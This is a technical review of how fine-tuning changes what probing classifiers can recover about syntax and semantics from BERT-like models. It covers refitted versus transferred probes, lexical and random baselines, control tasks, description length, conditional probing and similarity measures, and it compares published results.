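# How fine-tuning changes the linguistic information that probes find in language models, and whether the change predicts generalization

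## What are fine-tuning and probing, and why compare a model before and after?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on a particular task, after a much longer phase of training on general text. To probe a model, a researcher trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property such as part of speech from the model's internal states. Comparing probe scores from before and after fine-tuning shows how the task training changed what a probe can recover about grammar and meaning.

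Researchers are interested in this comparison because fine-tuned models often do well on data like their training data but much worse on different data. One possible explanation is that fine-tuning removes linguistic information that the model learned earlier and would have needed for the unfamiliar data. That explanation depends on several claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

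Most of the direct evidence comes from BERT, a Google model, and its close relatives. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (*BERT*, 2018) trained it on about 3.3 billion words from books and the English Wikipedia. They hid some words and trained the network to guess them from the text on both sides. As a secondary task, they trained it to judge whether one passage really followed another. This phase, called pretraining, uses no grammatical labels, but grammar helps with the guessing. For example, a hidden word between "the" and "barked" is probably a noun.

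BERT splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In the base version, each vector has 768 numbers and passes through 12 layers. Each layer recomputes every token's vector using information from the other tokens, so "bank" gets a different vector in a sentence about rivers than in a sentence about loans. A token's vector at a given layer is its representation at that layer.

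To represent a whole sentence, researchers either average its token vectors or use the vector of CLS, a special classification token that BERT's input format places at the start of every text. Devlin and colleagues note that the CLS vector is not a meaningful sentence representation before fine-tuning. Researchers who rely on it to compare a model before and after fine-tuning may therefore credit fine-tuning with information that the pretrained model already held in its other vectors.

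To fine-tune BERT for classification, Devlin and colleagues add one output layer on top of the CLS vector and train on labelled examples. If *C* is the CLS vector and *W* is a matrix with one row of weights per label, the model's label probabilities are softmax(*CW*ᵀ), where softmax turns raw scores into probabilities that sum to one. With three labels, the new layer has 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights. Training also updates all of the roughly 110 million pretrained weights. The training objective uses only the task's labels and neither rewards nor penalizes keeping information about parts of speech, so experiments are needed to find out what happens to that information.

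A few fine-tuning tasks recur throughout the literature. The sizes below are those that Devlin and colleagues give, except for stance detection.

| Task | What the model has to decide | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference) | Whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither | 392,000 |
| SQuAD (Stanford Question Answering Dataset) | Which stretch of a Wikipedia passage answers a question | 100,000 |
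| SST-2 (Stanford Sentiment Treebank) | Whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 67,000 |
| CoLA (Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability) | Whether an English sentence is acceptable | 8,500 |
| QQP (Quora Question Pairs) | Whether two questions mean the same | 363,000 |
| Stance detection | Whether an argument is for, against or neutral on a topic | 25,492 |

The stance figure is for the collection used in *Dive into the Chasm* (Waldis, Hou and Gurevych, 2024), which covers eight topics such as gun control and nuclear energy. The tasks differ considerably in how much they depend on grammar. CoLA is close to a grammar test, whereas the sentiment of a film review may depend on a single adjective.

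### How a probe works

*What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) gives the example sentence "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand", in which human annotators have marked "brand" as a noun. To probe BERT for part of speech, a researcher freezes its weights so that they no longer change, runs the sentence through it and stores the vector for "brand" with the label "noun". After doing the same for many thousands of labelled words, the researcher trains a classifier to predict the label from the vector alone. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which computes one weighted sum of the vector's numbers for each part of speech and picks the part of speech with the highest sum. The researcher then tests the classifier on words from sentences that were not in the training data.

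Tenney and colleagues used a slightly larger probe, a network with two layers, and gave it only the vectors inside the labelled span, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come through BERT. The probe reached an F1 score of 96.7 on part of speech (F1 combines precision and recall, and 100 is perfect). The same kind of probe scored 88.4 on BERT's initial word vectors, before any layer had mixed in context. So most of the score came from word identity, since many words nearly always have the same part of speech, and context added about eight points. A raw probe score means little without such a comparison, and researchers have developed several controls to provide one.

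The same method works for other properties. Constituents are the phrases of a sentence, such as the verb phrase "is a global brand" in the Disney example. Dependencies link single words. In "Atmosphere is always fun", for example, "atmosphere" is the subject of "fun". Semantic roles record who did what to whom. In "Mary pushed John", Mary did the pushing and John was pushed. For named entities, the probe has to classify "Disney" as an organization rather than a person or place.

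Detecting word-order violations requires a representation of the whole sentence. In *What you can cram into a single vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) swapped two neighbouring words in half of their sentences, producing strings like "What you are doing out there?". They trained classifiers on 100,000 sentences to tell the altered ones from the intact ones. People got 98% right, compared with 50% for guessing.

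### Why probe the same model twice

Measuring the effect of fine-tuning requires a probe score from before it as well as after, because a low score afterward may reflect a property that was already hard to read after pretraining. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a probe as a function *g* that maps *f*ₗ(*x*), the representation of an input *x* at layer *l* of a model *f*, to a property *z*. In this framework, the probe's score depends on *f*, *g*, the data used to train the model, and the data used to train and test the probe. A before-and-after comparison uses the same probing data and kind of probe, so the main difference is the model's extra training.

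The model before fine-tuning is the pretrained baseline. The probing change is the probe's score after fine-tuning minus its score on the baseline, and a negative change is a probing loss. If a probe scores 97 before fine-tuning and 95 after, the probing change is −2.

Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) made this comparison in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* to reconcile two earlier findings. Pretrained BERT encodes a good deal of syntax, but fine-tuned models often ignore syntax and rely on shortcuts, which are surface cues that predict the label in the training data but not in general. Either fine-tuning had erased the syntactic information, or the model still had it but did not always use it. Task accuracy cannot separate these possibilities, because a model would make the same mistakes in both cases.

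### Unfamiliar data

In-distribution data come from the same source as the fine-tuning data, while out-of-distribution (OOD) data differ systematically from the fine-tuning data. The generalization gap is the in-distribution score minus the OOD score. How much we can learn from a gap depends on how the OOD data differ.

One way to test generalization is to use a new topic. In cross-topic stance detection, a model is fine-tuned on arguments about some topics and tested on arguments about others, whose vocabulary may not have appeared in the fine-tuning data. Waldis and colleagues measured an F1 of 67.2 for BERT when the training and test arguments shared topics and 56.6 when they did not. The two set-ups divide the arguments differently, so the scores come from separately fine-tuned copies of BERT, and the training data changed along with the test data. Reuver, Verberne and colleagues (2021),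 in *Is Stance Detection Topic-Independent and Cross-topic Generalizable?*, found that performance also varied with the unseen topic, the stance to be detected and the combination of the two. An average over topics can hide this variation.

A new domain is a broader change, in which the task stays the same but the kind of text differs. For example, a model fine-tuned on edited prose may have to label social media posts. Vocabulary, sentence length, spelling and subject matter may all change at once. This makes the test realistic, but it also makes failures hard to trace to any one cause.

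Challenge sets test for a suspected shortcut more directly, using examples constructed so that the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The best-known is HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* to test models trained on MNLI. One shortcut they suspected, word overlap, is to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. The rule works for "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the judge". It fails for "The actor was paid by the judge" and "The actor paid the judge", where the words are the same but the roles are reversed. MNLI's training set contains 2,158 examples that support the overlap rule and only 261 that contradict it, so relying on the rule is rarely penalized in training. After fine-tuning, BERT did well on MNLI's own test set but scored 0% on the HANS examples that swap subject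 and object, where guessing would have given 50%.

Lost information is most tempting as an explanation for failures on HANS, because a model that could no longer tell subjects from objects would fail in exactly this way.

### From a lower score to worse generalization

The full explanation is a chain of three claims:

- Fine-tuning lowers probe scores.
- Lower scores mean that the model has lost linguistic information.
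- The loss of that information causes worse performance on OOD data.

Each of them can be false while the others hold.

Fine-tuning can lower probe scores, raise them or leave them nearly unchanged. Merchant and colleagues found mostly small changes in BERT, while Waldis and colleagues later found large drops in several models. In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, Mosbach and Khokhlova (2020) found that the changes varied greatly with the model, the fine-tuning task and the linguistic property, and they warned that increases should be interpreted as carefully as decreases.

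When a probe's score falls after fine-tuning, the information may still be present. Belinkov notes that researchers have taken a low score to mean either that the representation lacks the property or that it contains the property in an unusable form. A linear probe measures how accurately weighted sums of a vector's numbers recover the property, and fine-tuning can change this directly. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) reports that fine-tuning rearranges representations so that a linear classifier separates the labels more easily. A rearrangement that suits sentiment labels could leave part of speech still recoverable in principle but harder for a linear probe to detect.

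The opposite error is also possible. Tenney and colleagues' probe scored 88.4 on part-of-speech tagging from word identity alone. A model could therefore lose everything that context contributes and still drop only about eight points, as long as its vectors still identified the words.

Even a real loss of information may do no harm. A probe shows that a property is recoverable, not that the model relies on it, and Belinkov treats this as a main limitation of probing. He describes experiments in which he and two colleagues trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still recover it. Removing information that a model doesn't use in its predictions should not hurt its performance on any test set.

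A model can also perform badly out of distribution without having lost linguistic information. McCoy and colleagues attribute the failures on HANS in large part to the MNLI training data, partly because earlier tests had shown that BERT handles subject-verb agreement well, which requires telling the subject from the object. Those tests used BERT before fine-tuning, so training on MNLI could have erased the distinction. But Merchant and colleagues' probes still recovered most syntactic information from BERT after MNLI training, so the fine-tuned model probably had the information but based its answers on word overlap.

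Drops in probing performance might also accompany generalization gaps without causing them, for instance because aggressive fine-tuning produces both. A drop could then still be a warning sign of poor generalization, although protecting the probed information would not help the model generalize. Waldis and colleagues measured both quantities on the same models, so their study is one of the few that directly address how the two are related.

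### The state of the literature

Many studies use probes, but they concentrate on a narrow set of models. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles, collected up to July 2025, on what language models learn about syntax. Of the 147 probing studies whose outcomes they examined, 85% reported recovering syntactic information. Graichen and colleagues caution that journals and conferences favour positive results. They also observe that probes succeed at similar rates across syntactic phenomena, although the models' behaviour differs a lot between them. They take this mismatch as a further sign that a model may not use a property well even when a probe can read it.

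BERT accounts for 30% of the results in the review, and BERT with its variants for 58%. English was the only language tested in 69% of the articles. Probing has also become less common. The number of probing studies on BERT-like models, which read text in both directions, fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023. Graichen and colleagues suggest that awareness of probing's limitations was one reason. Research was also moving to causal models, which read from left to right and generate text, and studies of those models have seldom used probing as their main method.

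The same tendency appears within single studies. Waldis and colleagues probed generative models with 12 and 13 billion parameters as released, but the five models they compared before and after fine-tuning have at most 121 million.

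## How is a change measured against the pretrained model?

The probing change is a subtraction, so anything besides fine-tuning that differs between the two measurements ends up in the result. For a property *z*, such as part of speech, and a layer *l*,

Δ(*z*, *l*) = *S*₁(*z*, *l*) − *S*₀(*z*, *l*)

where *S*₀ is the probe's score on the pretrained baseline and *S*₁ is its score on the fine-tuned model. Researchers have to keep five things the same on both sides: the type of probe, the data that train and test it, the layer, the method of combining token vectors, and the effort they put into tuning the probe. They also need reference points, because a drop of two or three points can be trivial for one property and serious for another.

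### What has to stay the same

The choice of probe alone can move a score by several points. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on vectors from the language model ELMo to predict which word each word in a sentence depends on. On the same vectors, the simplest probe got 89.0% right and a network with two hidden layers got 93.9%. A researcher who used the simplest probe before fine-tuning and the larger one afterward would therefore measure a gain of almost five points even if fine-tuning had not changed the model.

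The result also depends on which layers the probe reads. Tenney and colleagues probed BERT in two ways, using either the top layer together with the initial word vectors or a learned weighted average of all layers. The average scored 1 to 3 F1 points higher. In a before-and-after comparison, however, a learned average can hide disruption in the top layers, because the probe trained after fine-tuning can put more weight on lower layers and score almost as well as before. Probing each layer separately avoids this problem.

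Mosbach and Khokhlova found that, for properties of whole sentences, the measured effect of fine-tuning depended on whether the probe's input was the average of the token vectors or the CLS vector. Probes also have settings, such as size and learning rate, and trying twenty settings on one model but two on the other would favour the first model.

Waldis and colleagues controlled their comparison by using the same linear probe before and after fine-tuning. They split the data in three ways and ran each split with three random seeds, so each score is an average of nine runs. Comparisons between fine-tuning tasks need further care because the tasks also differ in the number of training examples.

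### Refitted and transferred probes

A researcher can train a new probe on the fine-tuned model's representations (a refitted probe) or reuse the one trained on the pretrained model (a transferred probe). The two can give very different results.

Suppose fine-tuning only rotated every vector in the same way, turning each vector *h* into *Qh*, where *Q* is a rotation matrix. The original linear probe computed its scores as *Wh*. A probe refitted to the rotated vectors can learn the weights *WQ*ᵀ, which give *WQ*ᵀ*Qh* = *Wh*, so every prediction stays the same. The transferred probe keeps the weights *W*, so it computes *WQh* and may do no better than guessing.

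A refitted probe tests whether a probe of this kind can still recover the property, while a transferred probe tests whether the model still encodes the property in the same directions. If the transferred probe fails and the refitted one succeeds, fine-tuning has moved the information without removing it. Only a drop in the refitted probe's score is evidence that the property has become harder to recover. Unless stated otherwise, "probing change" here means a change in the score of refitted probes.

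A probe refitted on many labelled examples may learn part of the task by itself and so make up for structure that the representation has lost.

### How large is a drop?

One reference point is the lexical baseline, the score of a probe given only the model's initial word vectors. Another is the score on a randomly initialized model, which has the same architecture but no training. Merchant and colleagues report both for BERT. Their figures for semantic roles are as follows.

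| Representation | F1 on semantic roles | Difference from pretrained BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained BERT | 92.87 | |
| BERT after fine-tuning on SQuAD | 89.97 | −2.90 |
| Lexical baseline | 79.30 | −13.57 |
| Randomly initialized BERT | 77.83 | −15.04 |

A probe can thus reach almost 78 on an untrained network, so the realistic range for this property runs from the high 70s to the low 90s. Tenney and colleagues built a more specific random baseline from ELMo by keeping the learned word vectors and randomizing only the layers above. This baseline shows how much the architecture contributes just by mixing in neighbouring words. Across their tasks, the learned weights accounted for more than 70% of ELMo's improvement over the lexical baseline, and the architecture accounted for the rest.

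Dividing the drop by the gap between the pretrained model and the lexical baseline gives the share of contextual information lost:

share lost = (*S*₀ − *S*₁) / (*S*₀ − *S*ₗₑₓ)

After SQuAD training, the score for semantic roles drops by 2.90 points, which looks small but is about 21% of the 13.57 points that context adds. This percentage is calculated here from Merchant and colleagues' scores; they do not report it.

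Random variation limits how small a change a study can detect. Merchant and colleagues found that scores varied by ±0.5 points between training runs of the probe, by ±0.7 between fine-tuning runs from the same checkpoint and by ±1.0 between pretraining runs. Comparing a fine-tuned model with the exact checkpoint it started from avoids the variation between pretraining runs. The measured change then includes variation from two probing runs and one fine-tuning run. If these figures are independent standard deviations, the combined uncertainty is √(0.5² + 0.5² + 0.7²), or about 1.0 point. The drop of 2.90 is well outside that range, but the share lost could easily be from 14% to 29%.

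The share also has limits. It is calculated from F1 points, which are not units of information, and it becomes meaningless when context adds little. On a set of pronoun puzzles designed to resist simple cues, Tenney and colleagues measured 54.9 for BERT and 54.3 for its lexical baseline, with an uncertainty of about ±3. Because the gap is only 0.6 points, a one-point drop would count as a loss of 167%. The formula also attributes the whole drop to context, although the fine-tuned model may instead have lost information about the identity of the input word.

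### Edge probes

The semantic-role scores above come from edge probes, the design that Tenney and colleagues introduced. An edge probe labels one span of text or the relation between two. In "Mary pushed John", for example, the first span is "pushed", the second is "Mary", and the label is Mary's role. For each span *s*, the probe combines the token vectors *e*ᵢ inside it into a single vector,

*r*(*s*) = Σ *a*ᵢ*Pe*ᵢ

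where *P* is a learned matrix and the learned weights *a*ᵢ sum to one. It then joins the vectors of the two spans and passes them through a small network, which gives each possible label its own probability.

The same probe design works for parts of speech, phrases, dependencies, entities and semantic roles, so researchers can use it to compare how fine-tuning affects each one. However, the annotations supply the spans, so the probe could still label a phrase correctly even if the fine-tuned model had become worse at representing where the phrase begins and ends.

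Tenney and colleagues also used a baseline for local context, a probe on the initial word vectors that had access to one neighbour on each side. It closed 72% of the gap between ELMo's lexical baseline and the full model, or 79% with two neighbours on each side. Adding this baseline to a before-and-after study would help distinguish a loss of long-range information from a loss of information about adjacent words.

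### The structural probe and its bias toward nearby words

The structural probe, which John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced in 2019, tests for a sentence's whole dependency tree, whereas edge probes test labels one at a time. The distance between two words in this tree is the number of links on the path between them. In "The cat that the fox chases moves", "cat" and "moves" are five positions apart but directly linked, since the cat is what moves. "Chases" and "moves" are adjacent but two links apart.

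The probe looks for a linear transformation of the vectors that reproduces these distances. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) gives the predicted distance between words *i* and *j* as

*d*(*i*, *j*) = ‖*Bh*ᵢ − *Bh*ⱼ‖²

where *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ are the words' vectors and *B* is the matrix that the probe learns. Training adjusts *B* so that the predicted distances come as close as possible to the true ones. To recover a tree, the researcher connects all the words using the links with the smallest total distance. The usual score is the proportion of the true links that appear in the result, ignoring their direction and type. Applied before and after fine-tuning, the structural probe would show whether the overall geometry of syntax had survived, even if individual labels were still readable.

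Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, found that these probes are biased toward linking words that are close together. They trained probes on BERT-large and two generative models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, and tested the probes on constructed sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", in which adverbs separate the subject from its verb without changing the link between them. A distance of three words lowered accuracy on that link by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", the recovered tree tended to attach the verb to "cabinet" as well as to "keys".

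Links deep in the tree were also harder to recover, and the predictability of the words made little difference. The probes still did far better than a baseline that used only the distance between words, so they do detect syntax. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest several causes for the bias: most links in the probes' training data join adjacent words, the models may encode syntax in a form that no linear probe can capture, and the models may represent some structures badly.

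Using the same probe design before and after fine-tuning removes only some of this bias from the comparison. Short links dominate ordinary text, so the average score can stay high even if the probe stops recovering long ones. And if the probe recovered few long links before fine-tuning, its score on them can't fall much.

A later study, *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026), scored 42 types of grammatical relation separately in five models, including BERT and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. Scores were high for auxiliary verbs in passives and low for clauses like "because I forgot them in the oven". In BERT, three factors explained about 74% of the variation in scores between relations: the average distance between the linked words, the spread of those distances, and the diversity of the head words (the head is the word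 on which the other depends). Results were similar in the other models. A before-and-after study should therefore report changes by relation and by distance, since an average partly reflects which relations are common in the test sentences.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A high score may reflect the probe's own ability to memorize. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks, in which the labels have nothing to do with language. For part of speech, they gave each distinct word one of 45 tags at random and used that tag for every occurrence of the word. "Dog" might always count as a preposition, for example. A probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorizing its arbitrary tag. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

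selectivity = accuracy on the linguistic task − accuracy on the control task

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2 on real parts of speech and 71.2 on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control task because it could memorize more. Selectivity remains a standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents it as a way to tell whether a representation encodes a property.

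Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe's accuracy on part of speech was 0.6 points lower on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but accuracy on the control task was 6.0 points lower, so selectivity was 5.4 points higher. They suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, and that the probe on the first layer had been using it as a shortcut to the part of speech. If fine-tuning produced the same pattern, the drop in part-of-speech accuracy would probably mean that the model had lost some information about word identity, rather than about grammar.

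Two papers criticize selectivity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are too easy to resemble language. A lookup table with no learned parameters can solve them by returning the tag that each word had in the training data. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the probe was applied to a randomly initialized model, so the control score depends on the representation as well as on the probe. The second objection is serious for work on fine-tuning, because selectivity can rise just from a fall in the control score. Researchers should therefore report both accuracies, not only the difference.

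### Description length and compression

Accuracy also doesn't measure how easily a probe learns the labels. A probe may reach 95% on two models but need a thousand labelled examples for one and a hundred thousand for the other. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that captures this difference. It is the number of bits a sender needs to transmit the labels to a receiver when both already have the representations. A label to which the probe gives probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, so labels that the probe predicts confidently and correctly take few bits.

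The receiver does not have the trained probe, so its cost has to count too. In the version called online coding, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first *t*₁ labels go out with no prediction at all, at log₂ *K* bits each for *K* possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block, and they repeat this until all *n* labels have gone out. The total length is

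*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ(block *i* + 1)

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first *i* blocks gives to the labels in the next one. If the probe learns the property from a few examples, the later blocks are cheap and the total is short. Dividing the length without any probe by this total gives the compression:

compression = *n* log₂ *K* / *L*

A second version, variational coding, counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights as well as the labels. Voita and Titov found that its results agreed with those of online coding. Earlier work on image classifiers had found the variational estimates much looser, and *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) repeats that warning. Online coding is also easier to apply, because it uses an ordinary probe.

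On ELMo's initial word vectors, Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on random control tags (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%). By description length, the vectors encoded the real tags better, because those took 173,000 bits to transmit and the random tags took 302,000. Description length was also more stable. The accuracies of ELMo's two upper layers were so close that their order changed with the random seed, but their description lengths stayed clearly different.

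The baselines for judging a drop also depend on the measure. For semantic roles, accuracy was 91.9% on ELMo's first layer, 84.4% on the randomized version and 81.1% on the word vectors alone. The corresponding compression figures were 16.7, 9.7 and 9.3, so by compression the randomized version adds almost nothing to the word vectors.

If compression fell after fine-tuning but accuracy did not change, the probe could still recover the property but would need more data to learn it. Waldis and colleagues report both compression and F1 to allow this fuller comparison. The amount of probing data and the block sizes must be the same for both models, since both affect the description length.

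### Conditional probing

Subtracting a lexical baseline can be misleading when the baseline and the representation encode different information about a property. Suppose a layer encodes part of speech only for ambiguous words, such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb. Most words are unambiguous, so a probe on this layer would score lower than the baseline probe on word vectors, even though the layer holds the information that the word vectors lack.

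Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the probe both sources at once. If *B* is the baseline vector and φ is the representation under study, the score is

conditional score = Perf([*B*; φ]) − Perf([*B*; 0])

where the brackets mean that the two vectors are joined end to end, and the zeros fill the place of the missing representation. The representation now gets credit only for what it adds to the words. In ELMo, ordinary subtraction of the baseline showed part-of-speech information falling from 0.20 to 0.16 bits between the first and second layers. With conditional probing, it fell only from 0.22 to 0.20. In RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, the information that word vectors could not supply lasted into much deeper layers than earlier probing had suggested.

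To apply this to fine-tuning, a researcher would use the pretrained word vectors as *B* for both models. The second term is then the same before and after, and it cancels:

conditional change = Perf([*B*; φ₁]) − Perf([*B*; φ₀])

Here φ₀ is the pretrained representation and φ₁ is the fine-tuned one. If fine-tuning only made word identity harder to read, this difference should be close to zero, because the probe would get the words from *B*. A loss of contextual information would still make it nonzero. The method could also use one model's representation as the baseline for the other. Adding φ₀ to a probe that already has φ₁ would show what fine-tuning made unreadable, and adding φ₁ to a probe that already has φ₀ would show what it made newly readable. An ordinary probing change combines the two into one number, so gains on some words can offset losses on others.

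The bits in these results measure what Hewitt and colleagues call usable information, which is what a chosen family of probes, such as linear ones, can extract. Standard mutual information would help little in studying fine-tuning because it stays the same under any transformation that keeps different inputs different, just as an encrypted document contains the same information as the original.

### Similarity measures

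Similarity measures compare two sets of representations without labels or probes. They measure representational drift, which is any difference between the model's representations before and after fine-tuning, whether or not it affects linguistic information.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) starts by running the same text through the pretrained and fine-tuned models. Merchant and colleagues took 5,000 tokens and, within each model, computed the cosine similarity between every pair of token vectors. The RSA score was the correlation between the two models' tables of similarities. The score is high if most pairs of tokens are about as similar after fine-tuning as they were before.

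Centered kernel alignment (CKA) follows the same idea, which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) describes as comparing similarity structures instead of individual features. Let *X* and *Y* be tables with one row per token, containing the vectors from the two models, after subtracting the average of each column. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) gives the linear version as

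CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the two representations have the same structure. According to *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), CKA is among the most widely used measures of this kind.

Researchers can compute RSA and CKA for every layer on any text, which makes both measures convenient for locating change. But either measure can show little change where probe results change a lot, or a large change where probe results stay about the same. As *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) explains, neither measure changes when all of a model's vectors rotate together or grow by the same factor. After a pure rotation, CKA would therefore be exactly 1, although a probe trained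 on the pretrained model might fail completely on the rotated vectors.

Drift can also be large when no information has been lost. If fine-tuning stretches some directions much more than others, CKA falls, but a refitted linear probe can undo the stretching by adjusting its weights. Merchant and colleagues note that RSA picks up signals that may be unrelated to the model's behaviour. To reduce this problem, they pretrained BERT three times from scratch, fine-tuned each copy and averaged the results.

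CKA can also stay high when fine-tuning removes linguistic information, which is more troubling for anyone who wants to use similarity as evidence that the information has survived. For example, vectors might have two uncorrelated dimensions, one for topic with a variance of 10 and one for part of speech with a variance of 1. If fine-tuning sets the second dimension to zero and leaves the first alone, CKA is 10/√101, or about 0.995, which is close to its maximum of 1. But no probe could recover the part of speech from the fine-tuned vectors.

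## How much linguistic information do probes lose after fine-tuning?

In BERT and similar models, ordinary fine-tuning usually lowers probe scores by a few points. Some combinations of fine-tuning task and linguistic property show much larger losses, and a few show gains. The main studies, from 2020 and 2021, reached different conclusions. Merchant and colleagues called fine-tuning a conservative process, while Miaschi, Brunato and colleagues (2020), in *Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model*, concluded that BERT tends to lose linguistic information. Their measurements conflict less than these conclusions suggest, because the researchers fine-tuned on different tasks and probed different vectors.

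### Labels for words and phrases

Merchant and colleagues fine-tuned the 12-layer BERT on MNLI, SQuAD and dependency parsing. In dependency parsing, the model finds the word that each word depends on and names the relation between them. They included parsing as a contrast because earlier work suggested that pretrained BERT already held much of the information the task requires.

They then refitted edge probes for eight properties. Five were described earlier, and the other three were coreference (whether two expressions refer to the same thing), proto-roles (for example, whether a participant in an event was aware of it) and relations between two nouns, such as cause and effect. The table gives the probes' F1 scores on the pretrained model and how much they changed after fine-tuning.

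| Property | Pretrained BERT | After MNLI | After SQuAD | After parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.53 | −0.17 | −1.52 | −0.22 |
| Constituents | 84.35 | −2.18 | +0.08 | +4.35 |
| Dependencies | 95.45 | −0.51 | −2.49 | +0.18 |
| Entities | 96.19 | −0.34 | −0.96 | −0.62 |
| Semantic roles | 92.87 | −0.36 | −2.90 | −0.50 |
| Coreference | 95.72 | −0.49 | −0.84 | −1.22 |
| Proto-roles | 84.61 | −0.67 | −0.40 | −1.17 |
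| Relations between nouns | 79.50 | −0.75 | −0.37 | −2.53 |

Of the 24 changes, 21 are drops, all of less than 3 points. Only seven drops and one gain exceed random variation, which is about 1 point for a comparison of this kind. Fine-tuning on MNLI clearly lowered only the score for constituents. Fine-tuning on SQuAD lowered the scores for part of speech, dependencies and semantic roles, and fine-tuning on parsing lowered those for the three most semantic properties.

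The drops look larger as shares of what context adds to the lexical baseline. After fine-tuning on SQuAD, probes lost about 17% of this gain for part of speech, 16% for dependencies and 21% for semantic roles. After fine-tuning on parsing, coreference lost only 1.22 points, but that is also about 21%, because context had added just 5.82 points. These shares are calculated from Merchant and colleagues' scores and are rough, given the random variation. They are compatible with the paper's conclusion that fine-tuning caused no catastrophic forgetting, since most of the contextual information remained available, but the losses could still matter on difficult sentences.

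The largest change in the table is a gain of 4.35 points on constituents after fine-tuning on dependency parsing. The same model gained only 0.18 on dependencies, even though it was trained to predict them. One likely reason is that the edge probe is given the two linked words and only has to name their relation, which it already did with a score above 95 before fine-tuning. A probe that has to find the links itself has more room to improve.

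### Syntax trees

The structural probe is such a test. Merchant and colleagues applied it to each layer and found that, from about layer 5 upward, it recovered syntax trees better from the model fine-tuned on parsing than from pretrained BERT. After fine-tuning on MNLI or SQuAD, the probe's scores fell slightly, mainly at the last layer.

After fine-tuning, the proportion of true links in the recovered tree fell more than the rank correlation between predicted and true distances. A slight shift in the predicted distances can change which links are in the tree while leaving most distances in the same order. Merchant and colleagues therefore argued that the part of the representation that encodes syntax had changed little, even though the recovered trees were somewhat worse.

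Pérez-Mayos, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Evolution of Syntactic Information Encoded by BERT's Contextualized Representations*, used the same kind of probe to track syntactic information during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned BERT on six tasks for three epochs (complete passes through the training data) and saved ten checkpoints per epoch. At each checkpoint they refitted the probe on layer 7, where earlier work had found the most syntactic information. They fine-tuned BERT five times per task with different random seeds and averaged the results.

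Fine-tuning on either dependency or constituency parsing improved the recovered trees early in training, and the improvement lasted. Constituency parsing had this effect even though the model was trained only to label each word, without building a tree.

During fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging, tagging accuracy reached 95% within two checkpoints, but the probe's scores kept falling throughout training. Pérez-Mayos and colleagues had expected a grammatical task to reinforce syntax. Their explanation is that many English words are used mostly as one part of speech and adjacent words resolve most of the ambiguous cases, so tagging requires little information about the structure of the whole sentence.

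The other three tasks depend more on meaning. Fine-tuning on paraphrase identification lowered the share of recovered links slightly but steadily, and SQuAD lowered it a little faster. Semantic role labeling lowered it by about 12 points near the start, then more gradually. The rank correlations of distances stayed stable for all three tasks. Pérez-Mayos and colleagues conclude that such tasks mostly preserve syntax. That conclusion fits the stable rank correlations better than it fits the 12-point fall in recovered links.

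Pérez-Mayos and colleagues also state that their experiments do not confirm Merchant and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning is conservative. Yet the results are similar for the tasks both groups used for fine-tuning. In both studies, fine-tuning on dependency parsing improved the trees that probes recovered, and fine-tuning on SQuAD lowered the share of recovered links more than the rank correlations. The largest losses Pérez-Mayos and colleagues found came from fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging and semantic roles, which Merchant and colleagues had used only as probing tasks. However, Pérez-Mayos and colleagues found the SQuAD loss at layer 7, while Merchant and colleagues found it mainly at the last layer.

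In *Linking artificial and human neural representations of language* (2019), Jon Gauthier and Roger Levy continued to train BERT as a language model, but on scrambled text, which made word order useless. The structural probe's scores got progressively worse. The probe can therefore detect a loss of syntax when there is good reason to expect one, which makes the small changes after fine-tuning on MNLI more informative.

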